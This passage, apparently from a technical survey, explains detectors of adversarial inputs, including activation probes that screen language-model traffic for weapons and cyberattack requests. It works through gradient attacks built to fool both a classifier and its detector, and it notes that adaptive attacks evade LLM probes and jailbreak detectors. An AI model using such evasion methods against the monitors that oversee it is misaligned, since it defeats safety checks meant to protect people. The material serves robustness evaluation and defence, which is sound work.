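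Developers of language models now use small detectors of this kind in their products. A language model splits text into tokens and computes activations for each one, so a detector that uses those activations adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that Anthropic built to stop people from extracting information about chemical, biological and similar weapons. It computes sigmoid(w · ψₜ + b), where ψₜ holds the activations at token t and the sigmoid turns the result into a probability. The detector screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines it with a separate language model. The whole system flagged 0.05% of real traffic and used about a fortieth of the computation of Anthropic's earlier single classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and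 colleagues, 2026) describes similar detectors, developed at Google DeepMind, for requests to help with cyberattacks. Google uses such detectors in public versions of Gemini. Detectors trained on short inputs often failed on long ones. New designs handled long inputs better, but they did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the detector. Both companies' detectors look for harmful content rather than small changes to an input, so their results provide little evidence about detecting adversarial images.

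### An extra output class

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) began with a statistical test that compares two groups of inputs. The test could distinguish adversarial examples from clean images, but it usually needed a group of about 50, and sometimes 100. An operator could therefore use it to detect an attack, but not to identify which images to reject.

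They therefore added an extra class to the classifier, which handles one image at a time. A classifier with K classes gets one more logit, and the probability of "reject" is

P(reject) = exp(Z_{K+1}) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ), with j running from 1 to K + 1

The system rejects an image if the extra logit is the largest. The last hidden layer of the MNIST network has 1,024 neurons, so the extra class adds only 1,025 parameters, one weight per neuron and a constant. The operator can still adjust the rate of false alarms by adding a constant to the extra logit. For example, if the logits are 4 for cat, 6 for dog and 5.5 for reject, the answer is dog, but adding 1 to the reject logit changes the answer to reject.

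Grosse and colleagues first train an ordinary network and use its training images to generate adversarial examples against it. They then train a new network on the clean and adversarial images together, labelling every adversarial example as the extra class. Adversarial examples make up a third of each batch. The whole network learns to classify and to detect, whereas Metzen and colleagues train only the detector. But the adversarial examples are all generated in advance against the first network, so the new network doesn't train on attacks against itself.

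The table shows results on MNIST as percentages of adversarial examples. The saliency map attack changes only a few pixels, chosen for their effect on the classifier's output.

| Attack in training | Attack in test | Rejected | Correct label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.3 | 99.93 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Saliency map | Saliency map, up to 80 pixels | 83.76 | 0.02 | 16.22 |
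| Saliency map | Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.1 | 77.16 | 2.04 | 20.8 |
| Fast gradient sign | Saliency map, up to 80 pixels | 9.63 | 0 | 90.37 |

The first row probably overstates the protection. The fast gradient sign method increases the loss for the true class, which it can do by making "reject" more likely. It does nothing to avoid that class, so it may have pushed many images into it. The saliency map attack targeted the most likely ordinary class and got past the detector far more often.

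The last row shows that the design can fail badly against an unfamiliar attack. The extra class also reduced accuracy on clean images from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. When the task was to recognise malware in a collection of Android apps, the extra class gave no protection against the fast gradient sign method. The saliency map attack also still succeeded, although it had to change up to 5.8 features of an app instead of 2.3.

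A survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), questions whether the method would work on larger networks and datasets, since the tests used small networks and few classes. One reason for doubt is that the extra class has to cover every way of turning one class into another. Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs of original and target class, a thousand classes give 999,000, and the adversarial examples for different pairs may have little in common.

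### Learned centres instead of support vectors

The detectors so far are general-purpose networks that need adversarial examples for training. *FADER* instead starts from Neural Reject and Deep Neural Rejection, whose support vector machines compare an input with stored training examples, and replaces these machines with radial basis function (RBF) networks. For two classes, the formulas are

support vector machine: f(z) = sign( Σᵢ yᵢαᵢ exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖² / γ) + b )

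RBF network: f(z) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖² / γᵢ) + b )

Here z is the list of activations for the new input, yᵢ is the class of stored example i (+1 or −1), and αᵢ is that example's weight. The formulas look almost the same, but training can change more of the second.

| Quantity | Support vector machine | RBF network |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reference points | follows from training | the designer chooses it |
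| Reference points zᵢ | copies of training examples | learned, can lie anywhere |
| Widths | one shared γ, chosen by trial | a separate γᵢ for each point, learned |
| Weights and constant b | learned | learned |

The RBF network's reference points are called centres. Gradient descent can move them because the output has a slope with respect to each one:

∂/∂zᵢ of the sum = wᵢ · exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖² / γᵢ) · 2(z − zᵢ) / γᵢ

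Suppose a centre is at 0, an input is at 1, and the weight and width are both 1. The centre contributes exp(−1) = 0.37 to the output, and the slope with respect to the centre's position is 0.74. If the output needs to be higher, a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the centre to 0.07 and raises its contribution to 0.42. If the input were at 5, the slope would be about 10⁻¹⁰ and the centre would hardly move, so the centres' starting positions matter.

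Movable centres can do the work of many fixed examples. On a toy problem with three groups of points in a plane, the support vector machine kept 34 points, while the RBF network separated the groups with three. On CIFAR-10, the reduction was also large:

| Detector | Reference points | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Reject | about 5,000 | 0.915 |
| Neural Reject with RBF network | 100 | 0.911 |
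| Deep Neural Rejection | 25,555 | 0.913 |
| Deep Neural Rejection with RBF networks | 900, plus 100 in the combiner | 0.892 |

The last of these reductions lowers accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, although *FADER* describes them as having no performance drop. The 900 centres are split 500, 300 and 100 across the three layers. The combiner has another 100 instead of 10,000, which brings the total to 1,000. The accuracies appear to leave out the effect of rejection, because the threshold rejects 10% of clean images, which would otherwise limit accuracy to 0.90.

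The RBF versions also behaved much like the original detectors under attack. The test used a detector-aware attack that lowers the true class's score and raises the score of the strongest other class except "reject". With rejections counted as correct, accuracy fell more slowly than for the undefended network and about as slowly as for the original detectors. The change therefore saves computation without adding much robustness. Larger attacks still succeeded, as they had against Neural Reject.

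Accuracy even rose at first for very small changes, because the detectors rejected many slightly altered images and the test counted these rejections as correct. Chen and colleagues' objection to this scoring applies here.

The support vector machine's formula is also smooth, so an attacker could already compute a gradient before the replacement. But that gradient can be too small to use, a problem known as gradient masking. Attacks on Deep Neural Rejection often got stuck in regions where the detector rejected everything and the gradient was close to zero, so the attackers had to compute the gradient from a copy with wider kernels. An RBF network that learns very narrow widths could have the same problem.

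*FADER* trains the classifier and detector separately, although it calls the detector "end-to-end differentiable" and gradients could flow from it into the classifier. For CIFAR-10, it first trains the classifier on 40,000 images, then freezes the classifier's weights and trains the RBF networks on 10,000 other images for 250 epochs.

### Choosing between the four designs

The choice depends partly on whether the builder can retrain the classifier and which attacks are available for training.

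| Design | Reads | Works with a finished classifier | Trains on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metzen and colleagues | one hidden layer | yes | yes |
| Sperl and colleagues | all dense layers | yes | yes |
| Grosse and colleagues | last hidden layer | no | yes |
| *FADER* | one or three layers | yes | no |

*FADER* is the natural choice for someone with a finished classifier and no good examples of attacks, because its RBF networks learn from clean, labelled images. Metzen and colleagues' branch suits a builder who can attack the system repeatedly during training, and it can take its input from a layer that still has spatial detail. The alarm model in *DLA* is easy to attach when the classifier has several dense layers, but it transfers poorly between attacks, so it depends heavily on the training set.

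The extra class is closest to the integrated detector that Katzir and Elovici wanted. It adds the fewest parameters and lets the detection task influence every layer, but it requires retraining the classifier, which can reduce accuracy on clean images. Adding the class to a frozen network would avoid the retraining, but the detector would be a linear function of the last hidden layer and could use only the differences between clean and adversarial images that remain there.

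### Turning a neighbour vote into a softmax layer

A nearest-neighbour vote can become a layer too. A builder can take the soft vote that an attacker uses as a stand-in, make it the real detector, and replace the stored points with a few learned centres. With a single centre c_j for each class j, and squared distances, the vote turns out to be an ordinary softmax layer. Expanding the square gives

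‖z − c_j‖² = ‖z‖² − 2c_j · z + ‖c_j‖²

The term ‖z‖² is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax:

softmax(−‖z − c_j‖² / τ) = softmax( (2c_j / τ) · z − ‖c_j‖² / τ )

The right side is a linear layer with weights 2c_j/τ and constants −‖c_j‖²/τ, followed by softmax, so the boundaries between classes are flat. If a class forms several separate groups, the layer needs more than one centre for that class, or a hidden layer before the softmax.

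The cancelled term carried information about how far the input is from all the centres. Suppose two classes have centres at 0 and 1, τ is 1, and an input is at 10. The softmax layer gives the second class almost all the probability, although the input is far from both centres. An RBF layer with the same centres and a width of 1 gives two values close to zero, which is a reason to reject the input. Kernel density estimation and Neural Reject rely on this behaviour, so an RBF layer is the better replacement for their non-neural parts. Katzir and Elovici's detector uses only the winner of each vote, so a softmax layer is enough.

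### A neural version of the label-sequence detector

Katzir and Elovici reduce the activations' dimensionality with PCA, assign a label at each layer by a vote of nearest neighbours, and score the changes in label between layers. The following conversion illustrates how neural layers could replace these steps. It is untested and may not match the original detector's AUC.

For each layer i, a softmax classifier reads the activations aᵢ and returns a list of class probabilities:

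qᵢ = softmax(Wᵢaᵢ + bᵢ)

The detector no longer needs PCA, because a linear layer can absorb it. For a layer with 20,000 activations and ten classes, Wᵢ has 200,000 weights, which is a tenth the size of the PCA table for the same layer. The detector also stores no images.

The detector then uses the same soft switch that an attacker could use to smooth the original score:

sᵢ = 1 − qᵢ₋₁ · qᵢ

This is the chance that two labels differ if one is drawn at random from each list. The score becomes

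score = Σᵢ [ sᵢ log(pᵢ) + (1 − sᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

where pᵢ is the switch probability for clean images. When every classifier is completely certain, sᵢ is 0 or 1 and this is exactly the original score.

Suppose one layer gives (0.9, 0.1) for cat and dog, the next gives (0.2, 0.8), and the switch probability is 0.02.

- The dot product is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, so the soft switch is 0.74.
- The term in the score is 0.74 × log(0.02) + 0.26 × log(0.98), or about −2.90. A hard switch would give −3.91.

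If the second layer's output changes to (0.3, 0.7), the soft switch falls to 0.66 and the term rises to −2.59. The hard version would still give −3.91, because dog still has the higher score. Training can use the soft version's slope to adjust the layer classifiers, and an attacker can use it to make the switch less visible.

Uncertainty raises the soft switch even when nothing changes between layers, a problem the original detector doesn't have. If two successive layers both give (0.9, 0.1), the soft switch is 0.18 and the term is −0.72 instead of −0.02. With ten equally likely classes at both layers, the soft switch is 0.9. A large penalty could therefore build up over 34 layers for a clean but uncertain image.

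A builder could reduce the false switch by multiplying the logits by a constant before the softmax. Doubling them turns (0.9, 0.1) into about (0.99, 0.01) and lowers the false switch from 0.18 to 0.02. Too large a constant would make the softmax almost as abrupt as the hard vote and remove the useful gradient. The builder should also recompute each pᵢ as the average soft switch over clean images, because the old value counts only complete changes of label.

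The layer classifiers and switch probabilities can both be learned from clean images, as in the original design. This keeps the detector independent of any particular attack, but its score still doesn't depend on which classes are involved. To use the classes as well, a builder could pass the probability lists to a small network like the alarm model. For a 34-layer CIFAR-10 classifier, the lists contain only 350 numbers, including those for the input, but the network would again have to be trained on adversarial examples.

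## Attacking the classifier and the detector together

A neural detector is differentiable, so an attacker can use gradients to search for an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. A badly designed search can fail even when the detector offers almost no protection, and an evaluator who doesn't notice the flaw in the search will mistake its failure for robustness.

### The joint objective

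The usual approach is to add the two requirements together. Suppose L_cls(x′, y) is the classifier's loss for the true label y, and L_det(x′) is the detector's loss for the answer "adversarial", which is high when the detector considers x′ clean. The attacker maximises

L_cls(x′, y) + λ · L_det(x′)

over every x′ within ε of the original image. The number λ sets how much the detector counts. With λ = 0, the attack ignores the detector. With a very large λ, it tends to find images that the detector accepts but the classifier labels correctly. Projected gradient descent works on this sum just as it does on the classifier's loss alone. The attack that Metzen and colleagues used in training is a variant that takes the sign of each gradient before adding them.

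An abstain class needs a different objective. An attack that only raises the loss for the true label can push the image into the abstain class. The attacker has to raise a wrong class other than the abstain class, r, until it beats both r and the true class:

maximise  max over j ∉ {y, r} of Z_j(x′)  −  max( Z_y(x′), Z_r(x′) )

This is positive exactly when the system gives a wrong label. Suppose the true label is cat and an attacker is choosing between two altered images.

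| | Cat | Dog | Reject | Loss for "cat" | New objective | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0.17 | −2 | cat |
| Altered image A | 2 | 3 | 7 | 5.02 | −4 | reject |
| Altered image B | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1.41 | 1 | dog |

The ordinary loss favours image A, which the system rejects, and the new objective favours image B, which fools it.

The attack in *FADER* lowers s_y(x′) − max over j ∉ {0, y} of s_j(x′), where class 0 means "reject". This objective omits the rejection score because that score is a fixed threshold in the systems *FADER* tests. The attacker can't lower the threshold, but can raise the score of the best wrong class above it. The attack therefore continues past the first misclassification to look for the most confident wrong answer within ε. A learned abstain logit changes with the image, so the attacker has to include it in the objective.

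Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest change that produces a chosen label t. They minimise

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), with ℓ(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

The number κ is the lead that class t must have over every other class. Once it has that lead, ℓ stops falling, and the attack only minimizes the change to the input. If the classes i include the abstain class, the formula already covers it. The attack finds the constant c by binary search, since too small a c leaves the label unchanged and too large a c makes the change bigger than necessary.

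### Ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers and adapted this attack to each. Because the attack looks for the smallest change, they judged each detector by how much it increased that change. Fooling an undefended network took an average L2 change of 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 on CIFAR-10. A dash in the table means they reported no separate result.

| Detector | Adaptation of the attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
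|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | none, it attacks the new network directly | 2.26 | less than 5% above undefended |
| Second network that reads the pixels (Gong and colleagues) | detector output becomes an extra logit | 2.31 | less than 5% above undefended |
| Network on a hidden layer (Metzen and colleagues) | the same extra logit | – | 0.227 |
| Check on an image's later principal components (Hendrycks and Gimpel) | changes only the earlier components | evaded | useless even against an unaware attacker |
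| Classifier that sees only the first principal components (Bhagoji and colleagues) | none, it attacks the new network directly | easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network | – |
| Support vector machines on components of hidden layers (Li and Li) | none needed | rejects 92% of clean images | rejects 98% of clean images |
| Statistical test on groups of images (Grosse and colleagues) | none needed | misses a group of 100 | misses a group of 10,000 |
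| Kernel density (Feinman and colleagues) | penalty for low density | 3.81 | useless even against an unaware attacker |
| Variation between random runs (Feinman and colleagues) | loss summed over several random networks | 3.68 | 1.1 |
| Blurring the image before classifying it (Li and Li) | blur becomes the network's first layer | no increase | – |

The detectors that used another neural network, or extra layers, were the least effective of all. For Gong and Metzen's designs, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into one function with an extra class. If Z_D(x) is the detector's logit, positive for "adversarial", the extra logit is

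G_reject(x) = (Z_D(x) + 1) · max over j of Z_j(x)

Suppose the largest class logit is 6, for dog. If Z_D is 0.3, the extra logit is 7.8 and the answer is "reject", but if Z_D is −0.2, the extra logit is 4.8 and the answer is "dog". This construction works as long as the largest class logit is positive. The attack can then treat G as an ordinary classifier and aim for a wrong class.

They chose this form because it keeps the loss on a steady scale. The best c is roughly one divided by the size of the gradient of ℓ, so if that gradient varies by several orders of magnitude during the search, no single c works throughout.

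The attack always succeeded against Gong's detector. It also completely defeated Metzen's, although this required a 34% larger change to the images. On CIFAR-10, the changed images still look identical to the originals. Metzen's detector had trouble even with an attacker who didn't know about it. It caught 99% of simple attacks such as the fast gradient sign method, but the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught only 81% of the images from their own attack, with a false-positive rate of 28%.

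Kernel density estimation needed a penalty of its own. The attack adds to ℓ the term

max( −log K(x′) − m, 0 )

where K is the density and m is the median of −log K over the training images. The term reaches zero once the altered image has a higher density than half the training images, and then no longer affects the search. The attack first finds an image that fools the classifier and only then adds the penalty, because the two stages need different values of c. To save time, it computes the density from 100 training images instead of all of them.

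On MNIST, this took changes averaging 3.81, large enough for people to start noticing. On CIFAR-10, the attack didn't need the penalty. In 80% of cases, the adversarial example closest to the original had a higher density than the original did. The low density that Feinman and colleagues had found was therefore a property of the attack they used, not of adversarial examples in general.

The check on principal components had a similar flaw. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, so the border pixels are almost always zero, and the last components mostly measure those pixels. Ordinary attacks change the border slightly, which the detector detects, but an attacker who leaves those components alone goes undetected. The check also relies on the empty border, which photographs don't have.

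The choice of baseline matters when judging the system that classifies images from a few components. Its network was nearly three times as hard to fool with 25 components as with all 784. But an ordinary convolutional network with no defence was more accurate and even harder to fool.

Hiding the detector's weights from the attacker made little difference. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained one copy of Grosse's network on each half, and used adversarial examples made against one copy to fool the other. This worked 98% of the time with an average change of 5.3. The success rate was the same for undefended networks, with an average change of 5.1. Against Metzen's detector, 84% of adversarial examples made for one copy also fooled the other. Aiming for higher confidence raised this to 98% but required a 28% larger change.

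### An attack that failed because of its loss

Feinman's second detector runs the classifier with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, and rejects an image if the outputs vary too much. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of attacks by attackers unaware of the detector, so it looked much stronger than kernel density estimation.

Carlini and Wagner first attacked the variation-based detector as they had attacked Gong's, by turning the variation into an extra logit. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. An evaluator who stopped there could have reported that the defence withstood a detector-aware attack with full access.

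They traced the failure to the scale of the loss. The detector measures variation in the classifier's probabilities, not its logits. When the classifier assigns nearly all the probability to one class, a large change in the logits hardly changes the probabilities, so the gradient of the variation can be tiny at one point and much larger at another. As a result, no single value of the constant c worked for the whole search.

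Their second attack doesn't use the variation at all. It fixes several random choices of neurons, which gives K ordinary networks, and minimises the sum of their losses for the same wrong class t:

ℓ′(x′) = ℓ₁(x′) + ℓ₂(x′) + … + ℓ_K(x′)

If every one of these networks classifies the image as t, further random runs will probably do the same, so the variation will be low and the detector will accept the image. The attack therefore has to meet only this one requirement to both produce the wrong label and evade the detector. It succeeded 98% of the time.

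Dropout forced the attacker to change the images more. The average change grew by about 80% on MNIST and about fivefold on CIFAR-10, though people still couldn't see it in the CIFAR-10 images. The attacker had to find an image that fools many networks at once, which is about as hard as fooling a network without access to it. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detection methods that they had not completely broken, and in 2017 they thought randomness was the most promising direction for further work.

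### When the two gradients conflict

Even with losses on a steady scale, a weighted sum can fail because the change that fools the classifier may also make the detector more likely to flag the image. For example, in an image with two pixels, the gradient of the classifier's loss might be u = (2, 1) and the gradient of the detector's loss v = (−3, 1). The attacker wants to raise both losses. A small step in direction d changes the classifier's loss by about u · d and the detector's loss by about v · d, each multiplied by the step size.

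| Direction of the step | Classifier's loss | Detector's loss |
|---|---|---|
| u + 0.25v = (1.25, 1.25) | +3.75 | −2.5 |
| u + 0.75v = (−0.25, 1.75) | +1.25 | +2.5 |
| u + v = (−1, 2) | 0 | +5 |
| u + 2v = (−4, 3) | −5 | +15 |

Only a λ between 0.5 and 1 raises both losses. With λ = 2, the attack makes the image look cleaner to the detector but moves it back towards its correct label. The useful range depends on the lengths of the gradients and the angle between them. These vary between images and steps, so a λ that works at the start of a search may not work ten steps later.

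Bryniarski and colleagues dealt with this in 2021, in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. At each step their attack works on one requirement and removes the part of that gradient that would affect the other. While the classifier still gives the right label, the attack uses

u − (u · v / v · v) · v

In the example, u · v = −5 and v · v = 10, so the direction is (2, 1) + 0.5 × (−3, 1) = (0.5, 1.5). A step in this direction raises the classifier's loss by 2.5 times the step size and leaves the detector's loss unchanged, because −3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1.5 = 0. Once the classifier gives a wrong label, the attack instead follows v − (u · v / u · u) · u, which is (−3, 1) + (2, 1) = (−1, 2). This raises the detector's loss by 5 times the step size without changing the classifier's. A simpler version skips the projection and follows the gradient for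 whichever requirement the image doesn't yet meet, and neither version needs a λ.

The projection protects the other loss only for small steps, because the gradients change as the image moves. If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the projected gradient is zero, though this is unlikely with 3,072 values. Taking the sign of each entry, as attacks within an L∞ bound often do, also removes this protection. The sign of the projected gradient (0.5, 1.5) is (1, 1), and a step in that direction lowers the detector's loss. The attacker can avoid this by stepping along the projected gradient and then clipping the image to the bound.

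Bryniarski and colleagues used the method on four recent detectors. One was the alarm model from *DLA*, which reads the classifier's dense layers. Another plants "trapdoors" in the classifier so that attacks leave a recognisable pattern. The third compares the classifier with a second one that sees a transformed image, and the fourth looks for traces of tampering with methods for finding hidden messages in pictures. Bryniarski and colleagues report that the attack reduced accuracy to 0% on all four, and that the detectors caught none of the attacked images. Sperl and colleagues' joint attack had succeeded on only 84.1% of CIFAR-10 images, so some of the protection they measured was due to the weakness of their attack.

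### How one value of λ gives a false pass

In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) measured how much the choice of λ matters. Their detector looks for images unlike the training data and needs no change to the classifier. It combines three measurements: the overall size of the classifier's logits, how close the image is to a class boundary, and how much the output changes when the image is flipped or cropped. They don't claim that the detector withstands an attacker who knows about it, and their attack shows how far it is from doing so.

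The attack took 40 steps within an L∞ bound of 4/255, with one starting point per image. It scaled the two gradients to the same length before adding them, so that λ had a consistent meaning. It treated part of the boundary measurement as a constant when computing the gradient, because differentiating that part would have required second derivatives. For each of four classifiers, the table gives the percentage of 2,000 ImageNet images that the classifier got wrong and the detector accepted, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

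| Classifier | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0 | 96.0 | 95.3 | 70.7 | 26.2 | 24.2 |
| RegNet | 44.7 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 87.4 | 17.6 | 14.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2 | 82.4 | 86.5 | 80.6 | 24.7 | 20.2 |
| Swin-T | 16.3 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 31.0 | 21.6 |

An evaluator who tried only λ = 2 would conclude that the system resists the attack on 69% to 82% of images. At the best λ for the attacker in the table, the system resists the attack on 1% to 14%.

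The attack is even weaker at large λ than its success rates suggest, because they include images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Those make up 24.4% of the images for ResNet-50, 14.7% for RegNet, 20.0% for ViT-B/16 and 19.0% for Swin-T. At λ = 4 the success rates are close to these figures, so the attack seems to have fooled the classifier on almost no new images.

The size of λ probably explains this. The attack moves each pixel value according to the sign of the combined gradient. At λ = 2, the detector's gradient determines that sign wherever its entry is more than half as large as the classifier's, even if the two entries have opposite signs. The attack then often produces an image that the detector scores as cleaner but the classifier still labels correctly.

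Comparing λ = 2 with λ = 0 would have exposed the problem for three of the four classifiers, because the attack succeeded less often at λ = 2. An attacker who knows about the detector can always ignore it, so a detector-aware attack that does worse than an unaware one isn't searching well. For Swin-T, however, the success rate rose from 16.3% at λ = 0 to 31.0% at λ = 2. An evaluator could easily mistake that for a working attack, but λ = 0.5 reached 99.3%.

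The natural choice of λ = 1 is also unreliable. It comes within 2 points of the best result for Swin-T but falls 25 points short for ResNet-50. An evaluator therefore has to repeat the sweep for each classifier, even when the detector and the attack stay the same.

When the attack on ViT-B/16 failed, the detector was usually the reason. At the best λ, the attack changed the label of 99.7% of the images that the classifier had labelled correctly, but it both changed the label and got past the detector on only 85.1% of them. The attack used a single starting point for each image, so a more thorough search might have succeeded on more images.

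The images that Gursoy and Mansard made to fool *TriScore* also got past five simpler detectors at least 99% of the time, although the attack had not targeted any of them separately. These detectors use quantities such as the classifier's highest probability or largest logit. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that several existing detectors that use the hidden states of language models are also vulnerable to attackers who know about them.

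### Telling robustness from a failed attack

A failed attack can mean that the system is robust or that the search was poor. Several checks help an evaluator to tell which.

When ε, the limit on how much the attacker can change an image, is very large, the attacker can submit a clean photograph of another class, and the detector accepts most clean photographs. The attack's success rate must therefore approach 100% as ε grows. In its own tests, *FADER* treats an accuracy curve that never reaches zero as a sign that the attack overestimates robustness.

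The shape of the curve matters too, because robust accuracy with rejection can't rise as ε grows. In *FADER*'s tests with an attacker unaware of the defence, the measured accuracy of three detectors on MNIST rose at the largest changes. This happened because the attacker, instead of stopping sooner as a better one would have, pushed the altered digits through the region of another class and out the other side, where the detectors rejected them again.

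**The worst result for each image.** An attacker can run several searches and keep whichever works, so the evaluator should count an image as broken if any search breaks it. Suppose one value of λ breaks images 1 to 70 out of 100 and another breaks images 50 to 95. The higher of the two success rates is 70%, but the attacker can fool the system on 95 images by using both. The evaluator should also run separate tests for L∞ and L2 bounds.

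Running the attack from more random starting points makes it more likely to succeed. If each start had an independent 30% chance of finding an adversarial example, ten starts would find at least one 97% of the time. Starts near the same image aren't independent, so the gain is usually smaller. The evaluator can keep adding starts and steps until the success rate stops rising.

**Smoother kernels.** A detector that uses kernels can leave the attacker with almost no gradient, as Deep Neural Rejection did in *FADER*'s tests. A stored example at distance 5 contributes exp(−25/γ) to the score, where γ is the kernel's width. The magnitude of this term's slope with respect to distance is about 10⁻¹⁰ when γ = 1 and 0.08 when γ = 10.

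*FADER* uses a remedy called gamma smoothing, which takes the gradient from a copy of the detector with wider kernels. The evaluator still has to check the resulting images on the real detector. At every step, the attack also tries several step sizes, each double the last, and keeps the one that gives the best objective value. A long step can move the image out of a region where short steps make no progress.

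An attacker often has to rewrite the detector so that gradients can be computed through it, and a mistake in the rewrite can make the attack fail. Before their attack, Gursoy and Mansard checked that their version gave the same distribution of scores on clean images as the original.

Pintor and colleagues turned many such checks into automatic tests in 2022, in *Indicators of Attack Failure*. Their six indicators look at the attack's progress as well as its final success rate:

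| Indicator | What has gone wrong | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero or can't be computed | a smooth stand-in |
| Unstable predictions | the defence gives different answers for the same image | average over random choices |
| Silent success | the search passes through a successful image but returns a later, unsuccessful one | keep the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | the loss is still improving when the search ends | more steps or a better step size |
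| Transfer failure | the image fools the model under attack but not the complete defence | include the missing part in the attack |
| Failure without a bound | the attack fails even when it may change the image freely | a different loss or attack |

A joint attack that alternates between the classifier and the detector may fool both at step 23 but only one at step 40. Checking only the final image would miss this "silent success", so the evaluator should test every intermediate image against both the classifier and the detector. An attack on the classifier alone often ends in "transfer failure", where the image fools the classifier but the detector catches it.

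These tests can show that an attack is broken, but an attack can pass them all and still be weak. The first attack on dropout had gradients to follow, and its weakness became clear only when Carlini and Wagner examined how the scale of its loss affected the search. Whoever runs the attack still has to choose an objective that suits the detector.

Reporting only a detector's accuracy can also hide a weakness. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, because a detector with 60% accuracy could be useful or useless. On an equal mix of clean and adversarial images, a detector that catches 20% of attacks and never rejects a clean image has the same 60% accuracy as one that catches 90% of attacks but rejects 70% of clean images. Carlini and Wagner also recommend releasing the code and testing on more than MNIST, where several detectors looked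 far better than they did on CIFAR-10. They had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they tested because those had no public code.

Claims about new detectors still need this kind of testing. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) test a group of images at once, as the earlier statistical test did. They argue that the earlier test mainly compares averages, while adversarial examples differ more in how widely their activations spread and how they respond to random noise. With their new measurements, ten images are enough to detect attacks at 4/255 almost every time. They also report that the detector withstood an attack designed against it.

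An attack on such a detector needs a different joint objective: fooling the classifier on each image while keeping the whole group's statistics normal. The best change to one image therefore depends on the others. The attacker can also mix adversarial examples with clean images or spread them over several groups. Zhou and colleagues tested groups in which as few as 20% of the images were adversarial, but an attacker who needs only one success could use a smaller share.

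## Training the classifier and the detector as one system

The joint attacks that break a detector can also train it. At each training step, the builder attacks the current system, then changes its weights so that it gives better answers on the images the attack found. With θ for the classifier's weights and φ for the detector's, the problem is

min over θ and φ of the average of L_clean(x, y) + L_adv(x\*, y), where x\* maximises J(x′, y) over all x′ within ε of x

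The inner step searches for x\* with the weights fixed. It maximises an objective J that favours images that fool both parts, such as the classifier's loss plus λ times the detector's. The outer step keeps x\* fixed and moves the weights slightly down the gradient of the total loss. Both steps then repeat on the next batch, because the updated weights are vulnerable to different images.

Projected gradient descent solves the inner step only approximately. When it doesn't find the worst image, the outer step trains on an easier one, and the training loss is lower than the true worst-case loss.

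The builder also has to decide which outputs to count as correct for x\*. Suppose a classifier with an abstain class gives an attacked cat image the probabilities 0.2 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.5 for reject. A loss that counts only "cat" as correct is −log 0.2 = 1.61, and one that counts only "reject" is −log 0.5 = 0.69. A loss that accepts either is −log(0.2 + 0.5) = 0.36, and its gradient lowers only the probability of dog. This loss fits robust accuracy with rejection best. A system could bring it to zero by rejecting every image, so L_clean must require the correct label for unaltered images. Even then, nothing penalizes the system for rejecting an image with a tiny change.

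### Shared weights and frozen classifiers

If the classifier is frozen, the outer step changes only φ. Training then can't correct the classifier's mistakes, so the detector has to catch them, and there can be many. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report that ten steps of projected gradient descent lowered the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier from 95.4% to 0.2%, and that of an adversarially trained classifier of the same design from 82.7% to 53.6%.

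Ignoring false alarms, a detector would have to catch 73% of the successful attacks on the ordinary classifier to reach 70% robust accuracy with rejection, but only 56% of those on the adversarially trained one. But no detector could raise the adversarially trained system above 82.7%, its accuracy on clean images.

When the classifier and detector share layers, the gradient for those layers is the sum of the two losses' gradients. Training on the detector's errors can then change the activations it receives as input, which is impossible with a frozen classifier. But the two losses can conflict, because a change that separates the activations for attacked images from those for clean ones may also move the activations for cats and dogs closer together.

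Training the classifier also changes what the detector should reject. An adversarially trained classifier labels more than half of attacked images correctly, so rejecting every attacked image would discard many correct labels. Pang and colleagues therefore train their detector to recognise images that the classifier mislabels, whether attacked or not.

Even with a frozen classifier, designers still have to choose whether the training attacks target only the classifier or the detector too. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers a detector from one frozen classifier to another, trains on attacks against the classifier alone and uses detector-aware attacks only in the final test.

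### One detector for each class

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, a version of the work also known as *GAT*, give each class its own detector. If the classifier labels an image as class k, the system looks at detector hₖ and rejects the image if that detector's logit is below a threshold. The training loss for hₖ is

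average over images of other classes of max over δ of L(hₖ(x + δ), 0)  +  average over images of class k of L(hₖ(x), 1)

with δ inside the perturbation bound. The method is called asymmetrical because the attack alters only images from other classes.

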